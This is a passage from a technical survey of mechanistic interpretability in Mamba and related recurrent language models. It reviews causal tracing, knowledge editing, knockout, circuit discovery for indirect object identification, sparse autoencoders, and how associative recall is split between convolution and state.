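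Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Both effects match previous results on GPT models. The effect at the subject is more informative, because the model has not yet processed the relation in the prompt at that point. Any sufficiency test is likely to show an effect at the last token of the prompt.

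The switch between the two sites is abrupt. Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt has almost no effect up to about layer 46, but restores the answer completely after that. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this division between layers sharper in Mamba than in Pythia, a transformer of similar size.

The division between components was much less clear. In Pythia, the MLPs have their effect at the early site and not at the late one, but no component of Mamba shows this pattern. The state-space outputs matter mainly at the late site, the gates matter slightly at the early one, and the output of the whole layer matters at both. The researchers then restored the stream at "Jordan" while holding one path at its corrupted values. Blocking the state-space path, the gate or the layer's output weakened the effect. Blocking the layer's output weakened it most, partly because the other two paths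 pass through the output projection. Recall of these facts is therefore localised to token positions and ranges of layers, but not to one kind of component. The component tests also restored ten layers at a time, so they show only roughly which layers matter.

Editing provides another kind of evidence. Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. To make a model answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, a researcher records the input $k_*$ that $W$ receives at the last subject token and searches for an output $v_*$ that produces "England". The researcher then adds a matrix $\Delta W$ of rank one, so that

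$$(W + \Delta W)k_* \approx v_*.$$

A rank-one matrix changes the output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly the input matches one pattern.

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to three matrices in each layer: the projection into the main path, the projection into the gate and the output projection. They used the first 2,000 examples of CounterFact, a dataset of facts paired with false replacements. Their score combines whether the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, whether this holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether facts about similar subjects stay intact. Edits to any of the three matrices could score highly over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection scored highest. Edits to the main-path projection generalised poorly to rewordings in early layers, and edits to the gate projection failed abruptly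 at some middle layers.

A successful edit does not prove where the model stores the fact, because edits work in so many places. Any layer that can write "England" into the residual stream at "Macron" early enough may be able to change the answer, whether or not it normally supplies "France". The depth at which edits become less effective is more informative. Edits to the gate and output projections deteriorated after about layer 43, shortly before patching showed the effect moving to the end of the prompt, probably because an edit at the subject is too late by then.

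The model extracts answers differently for different relations. For each relation, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the computation between the subject's representation and the answer with one linear map, built from Jacobians averaged over five examples. The maps gave the right answer for more than half the facts in only 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 in Pythia. In both models, they did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

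### Blocking the flow from subject to answer

Patching locates information, and knockout tests how it travels. Because information leaks through the convolution, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked it before it got there. In ten neighbouring layers, they replaced a chosen token's inputs to the convolution with averages over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the token from sending information to any later token through those layers, which is less precise than removing one connection.

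The experiment covered 700 facts from six relations. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Blocking the whole subject lowered it at two depths. The first drop came in the first layers, because the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can identify the person. The second came at layers 43–48, where patching had also shown information moving to the end of the prompt. Blocking only the last subject token had its main effect around layers 20–21. Blocking it in the first layers had less effect, apparently because later layers compensated.

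Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to removing single connections. They set $\alpha_{t,s}$ to zero only between chosen source tokens and the final token, over nine neighbouring layers. For Mamba-2 they had to rewrite the layer, because the usual fast implementation never builds the matrix of weights. They tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 at three sizes each, plus Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model, and compared them with GPT-2. The main experiments used 672 CounterFact prompts that every model in the comparison completed correctly.

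In the scalar example, deleting token 1 at its source changes the three outputs from (2, 2, 4.6) to (0, 1, 3.8), while removing only its connection to token 3 changes them to (2, 2, 3.8). The output at token 3 is the same in both cases, but in the second, token 2 still carries information about token 1 into the next layer.

In every model, blocking the subject's connections to the final token in the middle-to-late layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were about 70% of the way through the network. Layers 43–48 of 64 are 67–75% of the way through, so two research groups using different datasets and interventions found the transfer at about the same depth. This is probably the best-supported localisation of factual recall in Mamba, although the interventions covered windows of nine or ten layers, so the transfer cannot be attributed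 to a single layer.

GPT-2 depended on information passing directly from the relation tokens to the final token most in the very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on it only in later layers. The Mamba result seems to contradict the 50% drop that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in early-middle layers, but their intervention also blocked information passing between the relation tokens. Both results could be correct if the relation tokens first combine information among themselves and it reaches the final token later.

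GPT-2 was also sensitive to blocking the first token of the prompt, while the Mamba models were not. Softmax is a likely reason, because it forces each attention head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no token is useful, and heads often put the surplus on the first token. Llama 3 and Mistral showed patterns like GPT-2's, which suggests that the difference comes from the architecture.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the final token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They leave this strange result unexplained. The last layers may normally spread probability over several continuations, so that removing part of their output exaggerates whatever lead the top answer already has. The correct answer was always on top because the experiment included only prompts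 that the models completed correctly. If so, the rise would reveal little about how facts flow through the models. Repeating the experiment on prompts that the models get wrong would help test this explanation, because the wrong answer's probability should then rise instead.

Endy and colleagues see their results as evidence that single connections can be blocked in Mamba despite the convolution. The results show that the method detects real effects, but not that it removes a token's influence completely. In "Beats Music is owned by", one of the test prompts, the convolution at "by" reaches back three tokens to "Music". Information about the subject therefore enters the final token's own $x_t$, even with every connection from the subject set to zero. Blocking the whole subject at once stops leaks from one subject token to the next, but not this leak into the final token. The measured drops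 may well understate how much the models rely on the subject.

The same study also tested which channels carry the subject. It ranked the channels in each layer by how slowly their states fade, then blocked either the slowest third or the fastest third. Blocking the slow channels had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fast ones did almost nothing. This localisation is useful but not surprising, because a fast channel could hardly carry a name to the end of a long sentence. Over ten tokens, a state that keeps half its value at each step retains 0.1% of it, while one that keeps 99% retains about 90%. More interestingly, the difference between blocking slow and fast channels was specific to the subject, and for the other tokens the two had similar effects.

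Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that such different architectures recall facts at similar places because they process text from left to right, and the end of the subject is the first point where a model can recognise it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) weakens this explanation. It applied the same kind of tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. These models also had an early site at the last subject token, although it was weaker and recall was more distributed. Left-to-right prediction may sharpen the pattern but does not seem necessary for it.

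### Newer recurrent layers

Mamba-3 may remove the leak through the convolution. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed the update so that each step also takes in the previous token's input:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \beta_t \hat B_{t-1}x_{t-1} + \gamma_t \hat B_t x_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ depend on the input. They report that this change, together with learned constants added to $\hat B_t$ and $C_t$, can replace the short convolution. The mixing of neighbouring tokens then happens inside the linear update, with no SiLU after it, so the split can account for it exactly. For any later output, token $s$ now has the weight

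$$\alpha_{t,s} = C_t\,(A_t\cdots A_{s+2})\,(A_{s+1}\gamma_s + \beta_{s+1})\,\hat B_s.$$

Knockout should therefore be cleaner in a Mamba-3 layer than in a Mamba-1 layer.

Mamba-3 also lets the input rotate the state, which makes the coefficients' dependence on the input a more serious problem. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A two-dimensional state can solve it by rotating half a turn at every 1 and staying still at every 0. The tokens then add nothing to the state and act only through $A_t$. The split would assign the whole output to the starting state and nothing to any token, even though changing any single token reverses the answer. Blocking a token's contribution would therefore have no effect. A trained model need not use exactly this solution, but Mamba-3 solves such tasks almost perfectly, while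 Mamba-2 does no better than chance.

In gated linear attention, a later token can also overwrite what an earlier one stored. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both correct their memory by a fraction of the error. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), a hardware paper, gives the steps. If token 1 has stored a 2 and token 2 writes a 5 under the same key with a correction of one half, the memory holds $2 + 0.5(5 - 2) = 3.5$, ignoring any fading. With the coefficients fixed, this still splits exactly into 1 from token 1 and 2.5 from token 2. A full correction would have erased token 1's contribution.

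*DeltaTrace* (2026) accounts for effects that fixed coefficients leave out. It compares a run with a reference run and traces the difference in output back through the memory updates to the gates and keys as well as the stored values. A token can therefore receive credit for what it causes the layer to forget. The method averages two decompositions of the difference, one based on each run, because the two can disagree. For example, suppose a layer keeps 0.8 of a stored 2 in one run and 0.6 of a stored 1 in the other, giving 1.6 and 0.6. Using the first run's retention rate, the stored value explains 0.8 of the difference and the change in retention explains 0.2. Using the second run's rate, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but there is no unique way to divide the interaction between the stored value and the retention rate.

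Even a correct account of the coefficients may not identify which parts of a layer matter. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied units whose step size responds strongly to the marker at the beginning of a text. In Mamba-1, where these units are channels, the step size was a fairly good guide to which channels mattered. Ablating the strongly responding channels raised the model's loss on the next eight tokens more than ablating a random set of the same size did. The difference was 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 nats in the largest. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability of the correct token falls, on average, to about 37% of what it was.

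In Mamba-2, the step size was a poor guide to which heads mattered. At the largest model size, it picked out 254 heads, about 5% of the total. Jiang and Zhang also ablated a set chosen by overall activation, which shared only 13 heads with the first, and the effect was at least as large. Perturbing the input-dependent part of the step size changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Suppressing a head removes everything it does, so the larger effect does not show that these heads specialise in the beginnings of texts. Without the selected units, the largest Mamba-1 and the largest Mamba-2 also both went from finding a detail hidden in a 1,024-token text in 30 out of 30 trials to finding it in none.

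## A circuit for one language task in Mamba

Indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Haklay and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, is a harder test for circuit discovery than recalling a single fact because the model must compare several names before it answers. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the circuit in mamba-370m, which has 48 layers and 370 million parameters. They chose it because it is the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy on their prompts.

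### Three names and five corruptions

A typical prompt is "Then, Anna, Ben and Carla went to the office. Carla and Anna gave a necklace to", and the correct answer is "Ben". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso preferred three-name prompts because they found that the two-name task was too simple and gave misleading results. A model can solve a two-name prompt by avoiding whichever name it read last, but with three names that rule still leaves two candidates.

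Each corrupted prompt differs from the original by one name. Three of the five corruptions replace the answer, which may be the first, second or third name, with a new one. For example, "Ben" becomes "David". The other two change a name in the second sentence. If "Carla and Anna" becomes "Carla and Ben", the answer changes to "Anna". The first kind of corruption helps trace the answer, and the second helps trace the information that rules out the other names.

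Let $d$ be the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the corrupted one. The effect of a patch is then

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupt}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch changed nothing, and 0 means the model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt.

### Layers 0, 15 and 39

The first experiment patched the input to one layer at one token position, leaving the inputs to the other layers unchanged. Averaged over 80 prompts, the effects were largest for layers 0 and 39, the first and fortieth of 48.

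Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. Layers 0 and 39 were again indispensable. But the researchers could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy if, at each step, they chose the layer that mattered least. The same was true of GPT-2 small, so this tolerance is not unique to recurrent models.

A layer can matter because it brings in information from other tokens or because it processes each token on its own. To separate the two, the researchers patched the inputs to the short convolution at every position. The convolution feeds the state update, so both routes between tokens then carried the corrupted name. They started with all 48 layers patched and restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran this search separately for each combination of template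 and corruption.

Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 0 usually works on each token in place. The experiment shows that the task rarely requires layer 0 to carry names between tokens, but what layer 0 does instead is less clear, because the patch also corrupts the changed name's own value on the layer's main path. Any in-place work on that name would have to go through the gate, or other layers would have to compensate for its loss.

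The search also leaves intact any transfer that is the same for both prompts. Adding the best layer at each step may not find the smallest set, and the set it finds may not be the only one. Jiang and Zhang found two nearly separate sets of Mamba-2 heads, either of which looked like the important one, which is a reason for caution here.

### Names enter the state one token late

To see what layer 39 stores, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each token's contribution to the layer's state, $B_i x_i$, with the state at every step, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). The contributions that stayed recognisable in the state came from the token just *after* each name, though the pattern varied with the names. The plots are not causal evidence, because a contribution can resemble the state without affecting the answer, so they warn against relying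 on the pattern.

Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted the names forward by one token. The convolution's weighted sum has a separate term for each token, so the researchers could patch each term alone. At the position after a name, patching the term for the preceding token had the large effect, so layer 39 does the shifting itself. Unlike the similarity plots, this evidence comes from an intervention.

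Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same shift in a Mamba model of 130 million parameters while studying how it continues repeated text, and they also traced it to the convolution. Two groups have now found the shift on different tasks and model sizes, which makes it one of the more secure findings about Mamba's internals. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why it happens. When a name had several tokens, the plots showed the line just after the *first* token, which suggests that other layers process the rest.

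The shift makes the convolution's leak a more serious problem for knockout. Layer 39 stores a name at position $k$ mainly through the term for $x_{k+1}$, so deleting only the term for $x_k$ would remove little of the information about that name.

### Overwriting a name

The next experiment tried to control the answer. For every name in every position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged 50–100 recordings of what entered layer 39's state update one token after the name. They then either replaced the recorded value with another name's average or shifted it by the difference between the two:

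$$x' = x - \mu_{\text{old}} + \mu_{\text{new}}.$$

Replacement worked adequately, but the shift worked better, making the model prefer the intended name more than 95% of the time. This is good causal evidence that a name has its own direction in the layer's input, added to whatever else is there. It is weaker evidence about the state itself, because the coefficients of the state update depend on the same input. The edit therefore changes how the layer writes to and reads from the state, as well as what it writes.

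Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, so the average for "Anna" in first place could replace the one for "Anna" in third. The model may not record the order of these names, or other components may correct a wrong position; the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names are mentioned for the second time, were much less compatible with those from the first three, so layer 39 apparently receives a different signal for a repeated name.

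Ensign and Garriga-Alonso argue that an earlier layer must produce this difference. The convolution could in principle reach three tokens back, but in mamba-370m the weights for the furthest token are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. It therefore uses only two earlier tokens, and the inputs "and Carla" and "and Anna" are similar. The argument has a gap, because the names enter the state one token late, when the convolution's input also includes "went" in one case and "gave" in the other. The presence of layer 15 in every set is better evidence that earlier layers move relevant information between tokens.

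### The connections around layer 39

The last experiments used an automated search for the circuit. The graph has 1,225 possible connections among the embedding (the initial encoding of the tokens), the 48 layers and the output. For a 20-token prompt, counting each connection separately at each position gives 24,500.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first ran edge attribution patching without distinguishing token positions and kept the fewest connections that gave at least 85% accuracy. They then pruned further inside the layers with ACDC. The resulting circuit reached 88% accuracy on held-out prompts, with an average $s$ of 0.84, and included the shift in layer 39's convolution. Accuracy probably rose because most of the pruned connections had been hurting performance.

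In the positional version, the 39 layers before layer 39 could each pass it information at five name positions, giving 195 possible connections, and the circuit keeps 184 of them. Most token positions drop out, which fits Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's description of their graphs as sparse, but hardly any layers do. Several layers, including 28, 31, 32 and 34, also exchange information about the names with one another in a pattern that they call complex and do not explain.

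All of these connections run between layers at a single token. Information moves from one token to another inside a layer, so the search does not examine the recurrence. The evidence about the recurrence comes from patching layer 39's state, which changed the answer when done at any step from the token after the altered name to the end of the prompt. Patching the layer's *output* changed the answer only at the final token. Layer 39 keeps the names in its state while the model processes the later tokens, then outputs what the task needs at the end.

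The positional search had also kept some of layer 39's connections at earlier tokens, with very low scores. Removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8% and $s$ from 0.877 to 0.873. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these connections are mostly spurious, or that a backup takes over when they are removed.

### A bottleneck is not yet a function

These experiments localise the transfer of names to the final token, assigning the transfer to layer 39 and its result to a time step. They do not show where the model identifies the indirect object, the name that the second sentence leaves out. The different signals for first and second mentions suggest that part of the comparison happens before layer 39. Layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 read layer 39's output at the final token, but the study does not establish what they do with it.

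A bottleneck will look important for any task whose information passes through it, just as replacing a recurrent network's whole state always transfers its answer. To conclude that layer 39 chooses the name, researchers would need to know how it makes the choice. The second mention of a name might cancel the first in the state, or the readout at the final token might ignore repeated names. Patching the readout vector $C_t$ separately from the information written to the state at earlier tokens would help distinguish these mechanisms.

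Even so, the result goes against the strongest prediction from feedback, that recurrence spreads every function evenly across layers. One layer stood out consistently across five corruptions and several kinds of intervention. However, the prompts are very uniform, and the study covers only one model.

### The case that Mamba's computation is distributed

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, also report a late bottleneck, but they describe Mamba's computation as "distributed rather than modular". They mostly analyse a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters, where they place the bottleneck at layer 20. In mamba-370m they place it at layer 40. To calculate depth percentages, they count layers from 0 in the smaller model and apparently from 1 in the larger, so layer 40 may be Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's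 layer 39 or the one after it.

Their "activation subspaces" are the individual entries of a vector computed for each text at each layer. To compute it, they average Mamba's hidden attention matrices in that layer, derive a weight for each token, and add up the hidden states with those weights. They call an entry delta-sensitive if it varies strongly between texts, reasoning that such variation reflects the step size $\Delta$. By this test, 668 of 768 entries are delta-sensitive, so the test does little to narrow the search.

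Sunku Mohan and colleagues chose layer 20 by decomposing the model's parameters into sparsely used parts and measuring the entropy of the parts' shares of the effect. Entropy was 1.19 at layer 20, compared with 1.02 at layer 19 and 0.92 at layer 21. They take this peak as a sign that information is squeezed through few parameters, but entropy is normally higher when shares are more evenly spread. The layer's effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions it uses, also peaked there. Both peaks fit a layer that spreads information widely at least as well as one that squeezes it through few parameters.

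The ablation results are also hard to reconcile. Ablating layer 20 changed the model's output distribution by a reported KL divergence of 813, where 0 means no change, compared with about 1 for its neighbours. Yet in a separate table, accuracy rises from 63.5% to 77.0% without layer 20, while removing either neighbour cuts it to about a third. The paper's explanation is that layer 20 limits the model's performance, but an accuracy gain is surprising after such a large change in the output.

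For their steering experiment, the researchers multiplied 435 entries at layer 20 by 5 and another 155 by 2, together 77% of the layer's entries. They had tuned these factors on general text. They report that retrieval of a detail hidden in a long text improved from 84% to 92%, and question answering from 66.7% to 76.0%. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, the average gain was 8.27%.

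Other steering figures in the paper conflict. For the original Mamba, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, which cannot both be true on one scale. It attributes the largest improvement to IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in its comparison of layers on IFEval, steering at layer 20 only matched the unsteered model's 72.5%, and steering at the other layers tested lowered the score. The comparison still suggests that layer 20 tolerates amplification better than its neighbours, but it does not show that amplification removes a bottleneck.

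The researchers also retrained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, which scored better on long texts. They made seven changes, including adding some attention and parallel states that fade at different rates, but did not test them separately. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, whether or not layer 20 was a bottleneck.

The claim that computation is distributed is based mainly on patching and ablating groups of features. The most influential group scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, and a second group scored 0.55 and 0.42. Because no group was sufficient alone, Sunku Mohan and colleagues infer that behaviour arises from cooperation between circuits. They give no scores for random groups of the same size, so it is hard to say whether 0.58 is low. A modular system would also produce this result, because a part that does one sub-task should not be able to do the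 whole task alone.

The paper's appendix, however, describes Mamba's computation as centralised and driven by a sparse set of influential subspaces, and puts the interaction between the proposed modules at about zero. The headline figure for facts is a reported 394.1% rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the answer, after the selected entries were ablated. That figure covers only one of nine relations, the original network of a television programme, and the average rise over all nine was about 198%. GPT-2's perplexity fell for seven of the nine, which casts doubt on whether the two ablations were comparable. The study offers some evidence that a late layer in Mamba is unusual, but very little for or against modularity.

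### Sparse features in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find units smaller than whole layers. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. They matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly across a million tokens of text. The average correlation was 0.74. Matching Pythia to a second Pythia trained from a different random start gave 0.76, and matching two SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more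 than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth in both models. Individual neurons showed almost no such similarity.

The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and any language model is likely to need those. Features that activate on the same text may still have different functions. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and a transformer but a functional similarity of only 0.23. However, their autoencoder compresses 768 values to 230 instead of expanding them, so its features are not the same kind as those described above.

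Dictionary size is another obstacle to comparison. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used 12,288 features for Mamba-130m and 32,768 for Pythia-70m, because no robust public dictionary existed for Mamba's middle layers. The paper acknowledges this confound but argues that the way Mamba groups its features still reflects the architecture. Dictionaries of equal size would be a more convincing control, since a smaller one may merge concepts that a larger one separates.

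These dictionaries describe the residual stream, whereas Young's WriteSAE describes writes to the recurrent state. A Gated DeltaNet layer writes a matrix to the state for each token, formed from one key and one value. WriteSAE learns features of the same form, so a feature can replace a write. Young tested this at 4,851 positions in a small Qwen3.5 hybrid. In 92.4% of cases, replacing the write with a feature kept the model's output closer to the original than deleting the write did. A similar test on a Mamba-2 model gave 88.1%.

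Beating deletion is a low bar, but Young could also predict what a feature would do. Suppose a feature has key part $w$ and value part $v$. Adding a small amount of it to the state changes the score of a candidate word by approximately

$$\Delta \approx G\,(w\cdot q)(v\cdot u),$$

where $G$ is the fraction that survives fading, $q$ is the later token's query and $u$ is the word's output vector. The effect is large only if the feature persists, the later token looks for it, and its content favours that word. For eight features, this formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes.

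The formula did not carry over to Mamba-2, and replacement worked no better than chance in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Retraining WriteSAE from other random starts produced similar numbers of each broad type of feature, but fewer than 1% of the individual features recurred. Another group would therefore have difficulty reproducing a circuit drawn with one run's features, even on the same model.

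## How recall is divided between convolution, state and attention

In associative recall, a model reads a series of key-value pairs followed by one of the earlier keys, and must give the value paired with that key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is "3". The task is a simplified form of induction, which means completing a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. The work on layer 39 did not establish which operations inside a Mamba layer do the matching. Associative recall makes this easier to study because associating keys with values and retrieving the right value are separate steps, and researchers can look for each one.

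Transformers usually solve the task with attention heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer copies the key "C" into the position of its value, "3". When the model reaches the final "C", a head in the later layer finds the position where "C" is stored and copies the "3" from it.

### Similar scores, different routes

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on associative recall. Each text contained 32 key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192, and the score was the probability the model gave the correct value. The transformer reached 100%. Based, which puts a short convolution in one layer and linear attention (a recurrent mechanism) in the next, reached 98.9%. Mamba reached 90.3% and DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, 85.3%. Hyena reached only 29.9%, and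 BaseConv and H3 stayed below 10%.

To find out how the models did it, the researchers corrupted the relevant key in the text, for example by turning "C 3" into "K 3", and left the query as it was. They then restored the original activation at the input to the second layer, one token at a time. If restoring the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer must already have copied the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the query's position does so, the first layer has already done the whole job. If only restoring the key's position works, the second layer does everything itself. The largest versions of the four best architectures gave these results:

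| Architecture | Intact text | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based store the key-value association at the value's position and retrieve it one layer later. Mamba and DeltaNet complete recall within the first layer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. In one smaller Mamba, however, restoring the key's position recovered 70.9%, compared with 74.4% originally, so the second layer performed the recall in that model.

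Tests of one-layer models confirmed the difference. A one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while a one-layer transformer and a one-layer Based failed. In three-layer Mambas, recall usually took place in the first layer and sometimes in the last. Finding the recall layer in one model is therefore weak evidence of where it will be in another training run of the same architecture.

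"Direct retrieval" explains little, though. Patching at the query shows that the answer is present there by the end of the first layer, but any mechanism within that layer that put it there would give the same result.

### Inside the layer

Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with short convolutions that covered four, three, two or one tokens, and with no convolution. The models learned the task if the convolution covered at least two tokens and almost completely failed otherwise. Based also failed when a long convolution replaced its short one. But a short convolution is not sufficient for good recall, since Hyena has one and still recalls poorly.

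The formula for each token's share of a state-space layer's output suggests why Mamba needs the convolution. Token $s$ contributes $C_t\,(A_t\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s\,x_s$ to the output at a later token $t$. For the final "C" to retrieve "3", some term needs a $B_s$ that reflects the key "C" and an $x_s$ that reflects the value "3". But the layer computes both from the convolved values at token $s$. If the convolution covers only one token, those values depend on that token alone in the first layer, so no term there links "C" to "3". A convolution over two tokens can supply the link by including "C" in the values computed at "3".

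Retraining shows that the convolution is necessary for learning the task, but not what it does in a trained model. The researchers therefore corrupted the key again and restored only the convolution's output, one token at a time. They expected the convolution to carry the key to its value, but found this in only one trained model, in its second layer. In the other nine models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the *next key*. In "C 3 F 9", for example, the information about "C" entered the state at "F", where a four-token convolution still covers both "C" and "3".

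Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction after all. The convolution associates the key with its value, the state stores the result, and the readout retrieves it at the query. Their earlier description was accurate for whole layers, but patching between layers can reveal only information that passes from one layer to the next. The method therefore reveals the association in a transformer, which passes it between layers, but not in Mamba, which forms and uses it within a single layer. Layer-level evidence alone would have led researchers to conclude that Mamba uses a different algorithm, when the main difference is which parts of the model carry out induction.

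The delay until the next key doesn't seem to be necessary. A convolution over two tokens reaches from "3" back to "C", but from "F" it reaches only to "3". Models with such a convolution still learned the task, so they presumably made the association at the value or split it between layers. Arora and colleagues call the delay unusual but don't explain it.

### Keys and values at varying distances

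In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after the key. This suits a convolution, which applies the same weights at the same distances everywhere. Natural language is less regular. In "Anna had soup and Ben, who came late, had fish", the food comes two words after "Anna" but five words after "Ben". Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to include this variation. A grammar builds each text from nested groups of symbols, in which the last symbol of each group is the parent of the others. The model has to name the parent of a given symbol.

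The results largely matched those for ordinary recall. Restoring the value's position worked for the transformer and Based, and this time for BaseConv too, while Mamba still performed the task in one layer. Mamba equalled or beat every other architecture at every size, which is surprising because it uses a convolution over four tokens to associate symbols.

Mamba still learned the tree task without its convolution. The largest version reached 93.4%, slightly more than Based at 92.2%, and restoration at the *value* now worked best. The model had learned two-layer induction like a transformer's, with the first layer's state replacing the earlier attention head. So Mamba's recurrent state can perform the convolution's function when the convolution is missing.

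It is less clear why this happened only on the tree task. Arora and colleagues point to the variable distances, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. The tree task uses 20 symbols instead of 8,192, its models trained for twice as many passes through the data, and some of its pairs are more common than others, so a model can partly guess. Training Mamba without convolutions on ordinary recall with 20 symbols would help separate these explanations.

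The researchers also withheld a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs from training. All the models did worse on these; the largest transformer's accuracy, for example, fell from 95.6% to 68.1%. Restoration mostly identified the same tokens for familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and neither route generalised clearly better than the other. The circuits are therefore not just a by-product of memorising pairs.

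### Induction in a pretrained Mamba

All of those models were tiny and trained on one task. Wang and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Mamba and Pythia, also looked for an induction circuit in their 24-layer Mamba, which was trained on ordinary text. They used path patching on prompts of random tokens in which A is followed by B and later appears again, so the model should continue with B.

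Wang and colleagues first replaced each layer's state in turn, just before the second A, with the state from a run that had a different token in place of B. This could not change the other layers' states. Replacing layer 17's state lowered the raw score for B by 8.1 to 10.2, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing layer 20's lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0. They describe the remaining layers as mostly irrelevant, which fits most of their numbers. But at distances of 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered the score by about 2, more than replacing layer 20's did, so longer gaps may involve more of the network.

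Next they patched the convolution's output in layer 17 at individual tokens. Only patching at the token after B mattered, and it lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. They then patched each of the convolution's inputs at that token separately. Corrupting the input from B lowered the score by 9.1 to 15.2, and corrupting the input from A lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4. The convolution therefore joins A and B at the token after B, and the state of layer 17 carries the pair from there.

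The two accounts agree most closely here. In "C 3 F 9", the next key "F" is also the token after "3", so both studies find the association at the same position and in the same component. Their evidence is complementary, since Arora and colleagues inferred the state's role mainly by elimination, without patching it, and Wang and colleagues patched it directly. Wang and colleagues studied one pretrained model, but the retraining experiments show that a small Mamba without the convolution can't learn the simplest version of the task. Together with the shifted names in layer 39, these results make a good case that Mamba commonly uses its convolution to bind neighbouring tokens before storing them.

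The accounts differ on depth, as expected when one kind of model has two layers and the other has 24. The claim that layer 17 is *the* induction layer also needs some caution. The experiment freezes the other states, so it measures each state's effect without any contribution that passes through another layer's state. If layer 12 writes something that layer 17 later stores, this test would not detect it. The patches also test only whether layer 17 is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison with transformers as qualitative.

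### Gathering and aggregating

Many real retrieval tasks involve longer text than a single key and value. In a multiple-choice question, each option may run to ten or more tokens, and the model has to return only the letter of the right one. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that transformers and Mamba models both do this in two steps. A gather head condenses each option into its last token, usually the line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads those tokens and selects the option that fits. In Mamba, a "head" here means a channel or group of channels.

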